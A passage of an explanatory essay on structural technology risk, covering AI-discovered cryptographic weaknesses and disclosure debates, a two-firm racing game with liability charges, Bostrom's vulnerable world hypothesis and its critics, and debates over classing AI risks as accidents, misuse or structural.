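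Outsiders have had to guess how serious the weaknesses are. After a briefing, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a version used in online finance. Both could be right if the new methods make an attack easier without making it practical. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and "valid" and said it concerned algorithms now in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

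Whitehouse added that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. Much of the remaining work is in the internal networks of large organizations. Whitehouse compared it to the work before 2000, when programmers had to correct dates in old software. Britain's deadline is 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for the rest.

A flaw does much less damage if it is found before the system is widely used. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The weakness cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day. HAWK was still a candidate, so the discovery didn't force the whole internet to upgrade.

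### Whether to slow the search

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The NSA didn't immediately respond to questions from AFP, the news agency that wrote the story. The companies appear to be continuing the research. In a joint statement citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, they argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

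They correctly argue, as part of their case, that the weaknesses were there all along. But a flaw harms nobody until somebody finds it, so the important question is whether attackers would have found it before defenders had replaced the old system.

Suppose that replacing the world's old encryption would take nine years at the ordinary pace and five if people hurried. If a hostile government found the weakness by itself in year 3 and used it secretly, the old systems would be exposed for six years without a warning, but only two with a warning now. Even if the warning helped that government find the weakness in year 1, the exposure would last four years, which is still shorter than six.

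The answer changes if the government would have needed more than nine years to find the weakness on its own. Without the research, the replacement would then have finished in time and nobody would have been exposed. With the research, and an announcement that led the government to the weakness in year 3, the old systems would be exposed for two years. The case for continuing therefore depends on how soon others would make the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses separately at about the same time, which suggests that others could soon do so too, although the companies haven't said whether they found the same ones.

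Shevlane and Dafoe warn against a related excuse, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasons this way, everything gets published. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

A narrower argument for a pause is that defenders have already been warned to upgrade, which is the main benefit of a warning. Knowing exactly how the attack works would help them little, since the remedy is the same, but it would be very valuable to a thief. The companies have reduced this danger, but not removed it, by restricting access to the findings and tightening security around their strongest models.

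But defenders need to know whether the replacement is sound. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. Their main result was a method that would in theory let a quantum computer solve some of the underlying problems faster, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes Anthropic as saying it has less long-term confidence in one family of lattices and more in another. A group of over 20 outside cryptographers recommended continuing the move to the new standards, combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and making each method easy to replace.

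Defenders would therefore lose little from a pause on turning known weaknesses into working attacks on old systems. They would lose much more from a pause on testing the new systems, because weaknesses are easiest to deal with before everyone has moved to those systems.

Secrecy also caused problems. Anthropic shared drafts of the lattice papers privately, and rumors of a catastrophic break spread before it published them. Elliot Glazer, a critic of the company, blamed its secrecy for "unnecessary panic". Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, put more of the blame on people who speculated instead of waiting, and pointed out that cryptographers plan for algorithms to fail.

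### Building the repair tools first

AI can also write patches, which might eventually close the gap between finding flaws and repairing them. Segal and colleagues searched the code changes cited in GitHub's security advisories for traces of AI agents and found them in 469 advisories. The records credited an agent directly in 448 of these. More than half of the 469 concerned flaws of high or critical severity. As with other counts of AI-written code, the true number is probably higher.

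It isn't clear that agents have made the process faster. GitHub took an average of 22.0 days to review the advisories with traces of AI, compared with 19.5 days for others published in the same months, a difference that could be due to chance. Both averages were shorter than the 35.2 days for advisories from mid-2022 to August 2025, but more than half of that improvement came from a change in how advisories reach GitHub. The study measured the wait for GitHub's review, not how long programmers took to repair a flaw or users took to install the patch.

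In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues propose that governments, funders and researchers consider the order in which technologies arrive, delaying those that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. The risk-reducing technologies include safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous; defensive technologies, which limit the damage it can do; and substitutes, which provide the same benefit with less risk.

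For software flaws, this would mean first building tools that check reports, write and test patches, and undo bad updates, and only then releasing tools that find flaws by the thousand. A substitute would be a programming language that makes memory-safety mistakes difficult or impossible. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly suggest that researchers prepare defensive tools before publishing risky work.

Some defensive tools also help attackers. One example is the detector built for Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. Filtering out the articles the detector recognized left ones that were harder to detect, and an attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same. A model that is good at repairing flaws also has to be good at understanding them, so developers can't easily release the ability to repair flaws on its own.

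Giving defenders access first is easier to arrange, and Project Glasswing does this. Its founding partners included Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business, Apple and Cisco, and it later grew to about 200 organizations, most of them with large security teams. The volunteers who maintain the clinic's booking software may get the reports but lack the staff to repair the flaws before attackers get similar tools, so early access would help them little. They might benefit more from a paid programmer for a year, or from a model that sends a tested patch with every report.

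## How technology can raise risk when nobody intends harm

Patients can be less safe for a while even when everyone finding and repairing a flaw in a clinic's booking software is doing their best. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that a technology can push competent, well-meaning people toward risky choices by changing what they can do and what they gain or lose by doing it. When that happens, improving any one person's conduct reduces the risk very little, so reducing it further means changing the circumstances that everyone faces.

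"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" compares unintended risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. Policies against misuse or accidents usually focus on the person who directly caused the harm, by punishing a culprit or training an engineer to be more careful.

### Railways, missiles and a test car

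Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway system before the First World War as an example of a technology changing people's options. Armies planned to move by rail, on timetables so tightly interlocked that a government had to decide quickly whether to mobilize its whole army or none of it. Even a government that only wanted to defend itself had little time to see what its neighbors would do. The railways worked as designed, and nobody misused them. Historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways contributed to the war, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence.

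Nuclear weapons show how a change in options can push a cautious government toward a reckless choice. A country has a *second-strike capability* if enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Suppose a government counts its own destruction as a loss of 100 and, in a crisis, sees a 20% chance that its rival will attack. If the rival has a second-strike capability, striking first would bring a certain loss of 100, while waiting would bring an expected loss of 20, so the government waits.

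Now suppose AI becomes good enough at combining satellite and sensor data to find nearly all of the rival's missiles and submarines. The government might then lose only 10 by striking first, because the rival would have little left to hit back with. It would still lose 20 by waiting. A government that cares only about its own survival does better by attacking, although it wants war no more than before. The rival can work this out too, which makes it more likely to attack first and so increases the government's loss from waiting.

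Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is, but Cold War history gives it some support. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that American war plans leaned much more toward striking first in a crisis before the mid-1960s, when both superpowers gained reasonably secure second-strike forces. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see a similar pressure in cyber operations, where a state may break into a rival's network early because it fears being too late, especially if AI shifts the offense-defense balance toward attackers.

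Pressure on the people who develop a technology can also make it less safe. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that braking too readily would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

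The Uber case fits the claim about pressure well but the claim about individuals less well, because one engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might have saved the victim. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could reply that another engineer under the same pressure would have turned the brake off on another day. That is plausible but hard to check.

How much one person's caution matters depends on how many others could cause the same harm. Suppose ten teams each have an independent 10% chance of making a disastrous release. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Making one team perfectly safe lowers that chance only to 61%. With two teams, making one perfectly safe would cut the chance from 19% to 10%. The structural argument is therefore strongest when many people face the same pressure, and much weaker when two or three companies lead a field.

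### A game between two firms

A simple game shows how competition can produce this pressure. Two firms are about to release rival AI products, and each can either test its product carefully or release it fast. If only one releases fast, it takes some of the other's customers. If both do, neither gains customers and both must pay to repair faults. Each fast release also does 2 units of harm to the public, for example through leaked records. The last two columns show what happens if a law charges a firm for that harm.

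| Firm A | Firm B | A's profit | B's profit | Harm to the public | A's profit with the charge | B's profit with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Fast | Careful | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Careful | Fast | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fast | Fast | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Without the charge, if firm B is careful, firm A earns 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A earns 2 by being fast and 1 by being careful. The same payoffs apply to B, so each firm does better by being fast whatever the other does. Both choose to be fast and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had been careful. The public loses 4. Neither firm wants to hurt the public, and neither has misjudged its own interests.

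With the charge, if B is careful, A earns 3 by being careful and 2 by being fast. If B is fast, A earns 1 by being careful and 0 by being fast. Being careful is now better for each firm whatever the other does. Both firms test their products, the public loses nothing, and nobody pays the charge. The firms also earn more than they did without the law, so they might have reason to support it.

A firm always gains exactly 1 from being fast, so any charge above 1 is enough, even if it doesn't equal the harm. But the chance of detection matters, as it does for penalties in training a model. If investigators trace only a quarter of such harms back to the firm, the charge has to be above 4.

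If one firm alone decides to behave well, its profit falls from 2 to 1, its rival's rises to 4, and the harm to the public falls from 4 to 2. This is a large improvement, so one firm's conduct does matter in a market with two firms. In a market with ten such firms, one firm's good conduct would remove only a tenth of the harm. If the harm depended on the number of customers instead of the number of releases, and the careful firm's customers moved to its fast rivals, there might be no improvement.

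The firms could also reach a truce without any law, if they expect to compete for years. Suppose each says it will be careful until the other is fast, and then fast forever. A firm that breaks the truce gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year, so it does better to keep the truce as long as it values next year's profit at more than half of this year's. But each firm must be able to see whether the other is testing properly. The truce also breaks down if the firms think this year's leader will win the whole market, because then later years hardly count. One of the questions Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking about any new technology is whether it makes competition look more like a winner-take-all contest.

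### When somebody else bears the cost

The harm in the last example is what economists call an *externality*, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Externalities are common in computer security. Someone who connects a poorly protected machine to the internet doesn't bear the full cost when criminals use it to attack others, much as a driver doesn't bear the full cost of exhaust fumes. Hospital directors choose medical record systems with billing and costs in mind, and patients, who care about privacy, have no say.

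The usual example in the economics of security is cash machine fraud. *The economics of information security* (2007), a blog post about a survey by Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, describes how American rules made banks pay for this fraud while British rules made customers pay. This gave American banks a reason to secure their systems that British banks lacked. Britain later reversed its rule. The comparison is useful because the technology was much the same in both countries and the main difference was who paid. However, it covers only two countries, whose banks probably differed in other ways too.

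The clinic has the same problem with its AI assistant. Its expected loss leaves out harm to patients, so it will spend less on protection than they would want. A law that made the clinic or the assistant's maker pay patients for leaks would change this calculation without prescribing how to build or run the system.

Liability has limits, however. A small company that causes $50 million of harm but owns only $1 million can lose no more than that, so the threat of a larger bill doesn't make it more careful. Patients may also be unable to show which of several companies leaked their records. In such cases, governments can set safety rules that apply before harm occurs, require companies to disclose incidents, or hold an intermediary responsible, such as an internet provider whose customers' machines are infected.

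The European Union's AI Act shows how hard it is to get the timing and penalties of rules right. It imposes duties on high-risk systems, including some that screen job applicants. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until then, a firm that has already paid to comply bears a cost that its slower rivals can put off, much like a careful firm competing with a fast one. But penalties based on vague or unworkable rules could burden careful firms as much as careless ones, so some delay may be worthwhile if it leads to better standards.

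In the United States, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until a month later. Auditors should make it more likely that somebody notices a shortcut, but the commitments are voluntary, and hiring an auditor doesn't make a company pay for harm to the public. In the game, this would be like raising the chance of detection while leaving the charge at whatever existing law provides. It could still help the firms keep a truce, since each would have more reason to believe the others were being careful.

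*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI organizations can drift toward failure without negligence or malice, even while completing every safety process, because the drift happens inside those processes. *Normalization of deviance* means that people come to accept a departure from safe practice because nothing has gone wrong so far. If a shortcut leads to disaster once in 100 uses, about three quarters of the teams that have used it 30 times will have had no disaster (0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%), and their records will seem to show that it is safe. An audit that checks only whether a team completed its procedures could therefore miss the drift.

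The evidence for this thesis is a pattern shared by three past technological disasters, but the same pattern may also be common in organizations that never had a disaster. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which also draws on past disasters, recommends designing a system so that the point of danger doesn't exist, which depends less on people staying alert. Removing an assistant's ability to send data out is a remedy of this kind.

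No authority exists to impose a charge on countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating "at machine speed." If the adversaries think the same way, both sides can end up with weapons that neither wanted to be the first to build. Treaties have sometimes solved such problems. The Montreal Protocol limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restrained missile defenses until the United States withdrew in 2002. Both sides can gain from such a treaty for the same reason that both firms gain from the charge.

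### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom asks whether continued invention could eventually make a catastrophe very likely. He pictures inventions as balls that people draw from an urn and can't put back, because they can't undo an invention. Most have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

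Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition." In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing highly illegal acts, no institution can reliably solve global cooperation problems, and people have widely varying motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

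Some black balls, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could build from glass, metal and a battery, would cause catastrophe only if someone with terrible intentions used them. Others would tempt powerful states to attack, for example by making a first strike safe. Two further kinds could cause catastrophe without malice or an attack.

A discovery can carry a hidden danger. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Colleagues calculated that it wouldn't, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new bomb, tested as Castle Bravo, would yield 6 megatons, with a range from 4 to 8. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction, but it did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned the inhabitants of nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese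 fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that the scientists made their mistake in calculating the bomb's yield and not in calculating whether the atmosphere would ignite.

Bostrom limits this kind to cases where people would have gone ahead even if they had all been cooperating, because they wrongly believed the benefits outweighed the risks. Suppose instead that the scientists of the 1940s had known of a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and had needed ten years of study to rule it out. They might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Germany would build one first. Bostrom would then blame the rivalry more than bad luck. The structural argument applies here too, but the harm would fall on the whole world.

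In the other kind, a great many people each do slight damage. Bostrom's example is a worse version of global warming. When he wrote, typical projections were for a rise of 3 to 4.5°C by 2100 without significant action. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, the same driving, farming and manufacturing might have warmed the planet by 15 or 20°C, even though no single driver would have done noticeable harm.

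Bostrom uses a thought experiment to show why appeals to conscience would probably fail here. In it, an action saves each person who takes it some percentage of their yearly income, but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half of humanity. Even if people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2% to tempt them, this would prevent disaster only if the saving fell between 1% and 2%, and one person's restraint would do almost nothing. The security problems of AI-written code are similar, since each project that accepts slightly riskier code adds a little to everyone's exposure, but the evidence so far doesn't suggest damage on anything like the scale Bostrom imagines.

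### Objections to the hypothesis and its remedies

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an online essay, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue. The first point matters for weapons that any individual could build, but not for the scenario of many slight harms, in which everyone may wish the others well. The second point is consistent with the hypothesis, which begins "if technological development continues." Stopping development would be a way out, but Bostrom thinks ending invention altogether would be extremely harmful. He does favor influencing the order in which technologies arrive, as Sandbrink and colleagues do.

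A more serious weakness is that the hypothesis is nearly impossible to refute. Its claim is that people will reach the dangerous capabilities "at some point," so a thousand safe years would not disprove it. It is therefore mostly useful as a reason to look for particular dangers.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks the urn is misleading for a similar reason. Random draws suggest that nobody can know what is coming, but technologies build on one another. Ćirković proposes mapping them in advance so that researchers can find the dangerous ones and leave them alone. The map can leave out details, just as a good mechanic can know what each group of car parts does and which parts tend to fail without knowing every part. Bostrom partly accepts the point, suggesting that we imagine balls with different textures that give clues to their color. Mapping would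 help most with dangers that follow from known science. It would help less with hidden dangers, as at Castle Bravo, where the scientists had a map, in a sense, but it contained an error.

Manheim (2020) argues that civilization could become vulnerable without any black ball. In Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, harmless inventions accumulate until so many systems depend on each other that a single shock can bring them all down. If a system needs all of its parts, and each part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, then

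chance that the system fails = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ)

Manheim compares old and modern farms. An efficient farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals. If each had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the farm had about a 3% chance of failing. A modern farm also relies on satellites, computer chips, internet connections and remote servers. With 50 such parts at 1% each, its chance of failing would be about 39%. To bring that back to 3%, each part's chance of failing would have to drop to about 0.06%. Real farms have substitutes and reserves, so these figures exaggerate the risk, but the model shows that parts must become much more reliable as their number grows.

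Manheim's argument assumes that at least one essential system, such as food or communications, will keep trading resilience for efficiency, that economic growth won't make resources so abundant that spare capacity becomes cheap, and that weaknesses will stay hard to find in advance. Computer networks seem to be a counterexample, because they are complex but not fragile. Manheim replies that engineers designed them to survive the faults they expected, which doesn't guarantee that they will survive others. That is a fair reply, but it implies that deliberate design can do a lot to reverse the trend toward fragility. Perrow's idea of normal accidents also casts doubt on whether designers can foresee enough.

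Critics have objected most strongly to Bostrom's remedies. For a world in which any individual could cause mass destruction, he describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behavior. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object that measures taken in the name of "humanity" can serve a global security elite and extend hierarchies between countries. They also point out that a threat is direct and near, while a risk can be distant and uncertain. Emergency powers can end when a threat does, but they may never end if they are meant to address possible future risks.

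Some of Bostrom's defenders think that critics misread him. One commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another online essay, stresses that he calls for mass surveillance only on the assumption that a single person could cause a catastrophe, for example with a pathogen that kills billions. Bostrom also acknowledges that such a system could help despots, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. But this defense goes a little too far, because he also argues that the warning might come only days or hours ahead, so states might need to build the system beforehand and keep it on standby. Hobson and Corry's worry also applies to a standby system.

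Surveillance is mostly irrelevant, though, to harms that need no malice. Bostrom says that his worse version of global warming wouldn't require it, because emissions build up slowly, governments can charge polluters afterward, and it doesn't matter much if a few escape. He thinks the world lacks an institution that could make every country take part. Such an institution would apply the charge from the two-firm game on a global scale. This proposal is much less frightening than making everyone wear a camera, although an institution with that much power over governments has dangers of its own.

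### Whether "accident" hides negligence

The structural perspective began as a criticism of sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents. David Krueger makes the criticism more sharply in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), where "x-risk" means a risk to humanity's survival. He argues that calling a disaster an accident absolves the people who built and released the system, who should have known better and in some cases probably did. He also objects to calling it misuse, because that suggests a villain who wanted the result. Krueger thinks most of the danger comes from somewhat selfish people who accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit.

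Existing definitions give Krueger some support. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential early research agenda, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from machine learning systems, which leaves open whether anyone was careless. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes accidents as happening even though developers had good intentions and followed reasonable safety practices. Under that definition, calling the Uber crash an accident would clear the engineers of carelessness before anyone had examined what they did. Krueger accepts that the earlier usage was probably a helpful simplification when the point was that AI could do harm without anyone intending it.

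Several researchers replied that calling something an accident doesn't absolve anyone. Rohin Shah pointed to the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing. Steven Byrnes gave the example of a driver who shuts their eyes on a dare and accidentally drives into a shop. Shah added that "structural" sounds worse, because it suggests that the fault lay in the situation rather than with anyone in particular. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that the word "accident" makes people think developers just need to take more care, when competition will keep pushing them to take less.

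Each seems to be right about a different question. Calling a harm an "accident" or "structural" describes its cause but doesn't settle who deserves blame for it. Uber's engineers chose to switch off a brake under pressure that might lead others to do the same. That choice is still a reason to hold them, or the managers who created the pressure, responsible. In the two-firm game, each firm could also know exactly how much harm it was doing to the public, but the charge works whether or not anyone blames the firms.

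Byrnes defended the distinction between a system doing what its makers wanted and a system doing something they never wanted, because newcomers often assume that only the first could be dangerous. But he agreed that dividing risks into accidents and misuse leaves some out. If two countries each used AI to try to win a war and the fighting killed everyone, the systems would have followed orders, and neither country would necessarily have been a "bad actor."

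### Whether everything is structural

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone accept that nearly every risk has structural causes, because incentives influence nearly every decision. They therefore think it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. A better question is how much changing the incentives would reduce a given risk, compared with other measures. They also distinguish two kinds of structural risk that people tend to conflate. In the first, incentives make an AI system more dangerous, as at Uber. In the second, AI makes a different danger worse, as when better sensors make nuclear war more likely.

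*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines structural harm much more narrowly. It counts a harm as structural only if changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment (how well its goals match its makers' intentions) or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. The nuclear case meets this definition if both governments are afraid. The Uber crash does not, because leaving the brake on would probably have prevented the death. The Medicare incident does not either, because OpenAI could have restricted its own model.

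The narrow definition is more useful for deciding who should act. A developer can fix its own model's controls, but the DeepMind researchers note that structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't create alone. Their strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment for that reason. However, a company can misuse the narrow definition by calling any inconvenient problem structural and waiting for somebody else to fix it. The brake that Uber's engineers switched off isn't a structural problem under this definition, even though competition explains why they did it.

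A related complaint is that nobody can measure structural risk. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) admits that these risks are difficult to separate from one another and calls sorting them a chicken-and-egg problem. He tries to make the idea more precise by dividing structural risk into three categories. In the first, an existing structure comes before the AI system, as when a race between companies leads one to release an untested model. In the second, the AI system comes first, as when a tool lowers the skill needed for a chemical weapon. The third is feedback loops, in which each effect strengthens its own cause.

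Kilian's example of a loop is the rivalry between the United States and China. China's policy of combining civilian and military research increased American distrust. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips, which created a black market in chips and sped up China's efforts to make its own. Each step gave the other side a reason for the next one. Treating the rivalry as a loop improves on the original argument, which considers how AI affects incentives separately from how incentives affect AI. It also explains why small changes can matter. A treaty or a telephone hotline that slightly weakens the reaction in each round could greatly reduce the total escalation, just as slightly weaker reactions among funds that sell because others have sold could greatly reduce total selling.

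The strength of those reactions is hard to measure. Kilian proposes simulations and an index of structural risk built on three drivers (trust, power and incentives), but the index would depend heavily on how its designers weighted such different things. Testing particular predictions seems more promising. If the structural argument is right, firms should become more careful when a law makes them pay for harm, even if the same people still work there. Researchers can check this by comparing countries or periods with different rules, as Anderson and Moore did with cash machines, and could do the same for AI firms once the European duties take effect. If firms did not become more careful, that would count against the argument in that setting.

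Technology also removes risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that their structural perspective reveals a category of benefits as well as dangers, and Bostrom calls the overall effect of past inventions overwhelmingly positive. Missile submarines are one of the clearest cases of a structural benefit. Because an attacker couldn't expect to find them all, striking first was pointless, and both superpowers had a reason to wait. Hardened missile silos had a mixed effect. They protected a country's weapons against a first strike, but a large enough number of them could also threaten the other side's forces. The structural argument therefore isn't enough to predict whether a new AI system will raise or lower risk. That requires working out what each side would gain, given that system, by acting first or taking less care.
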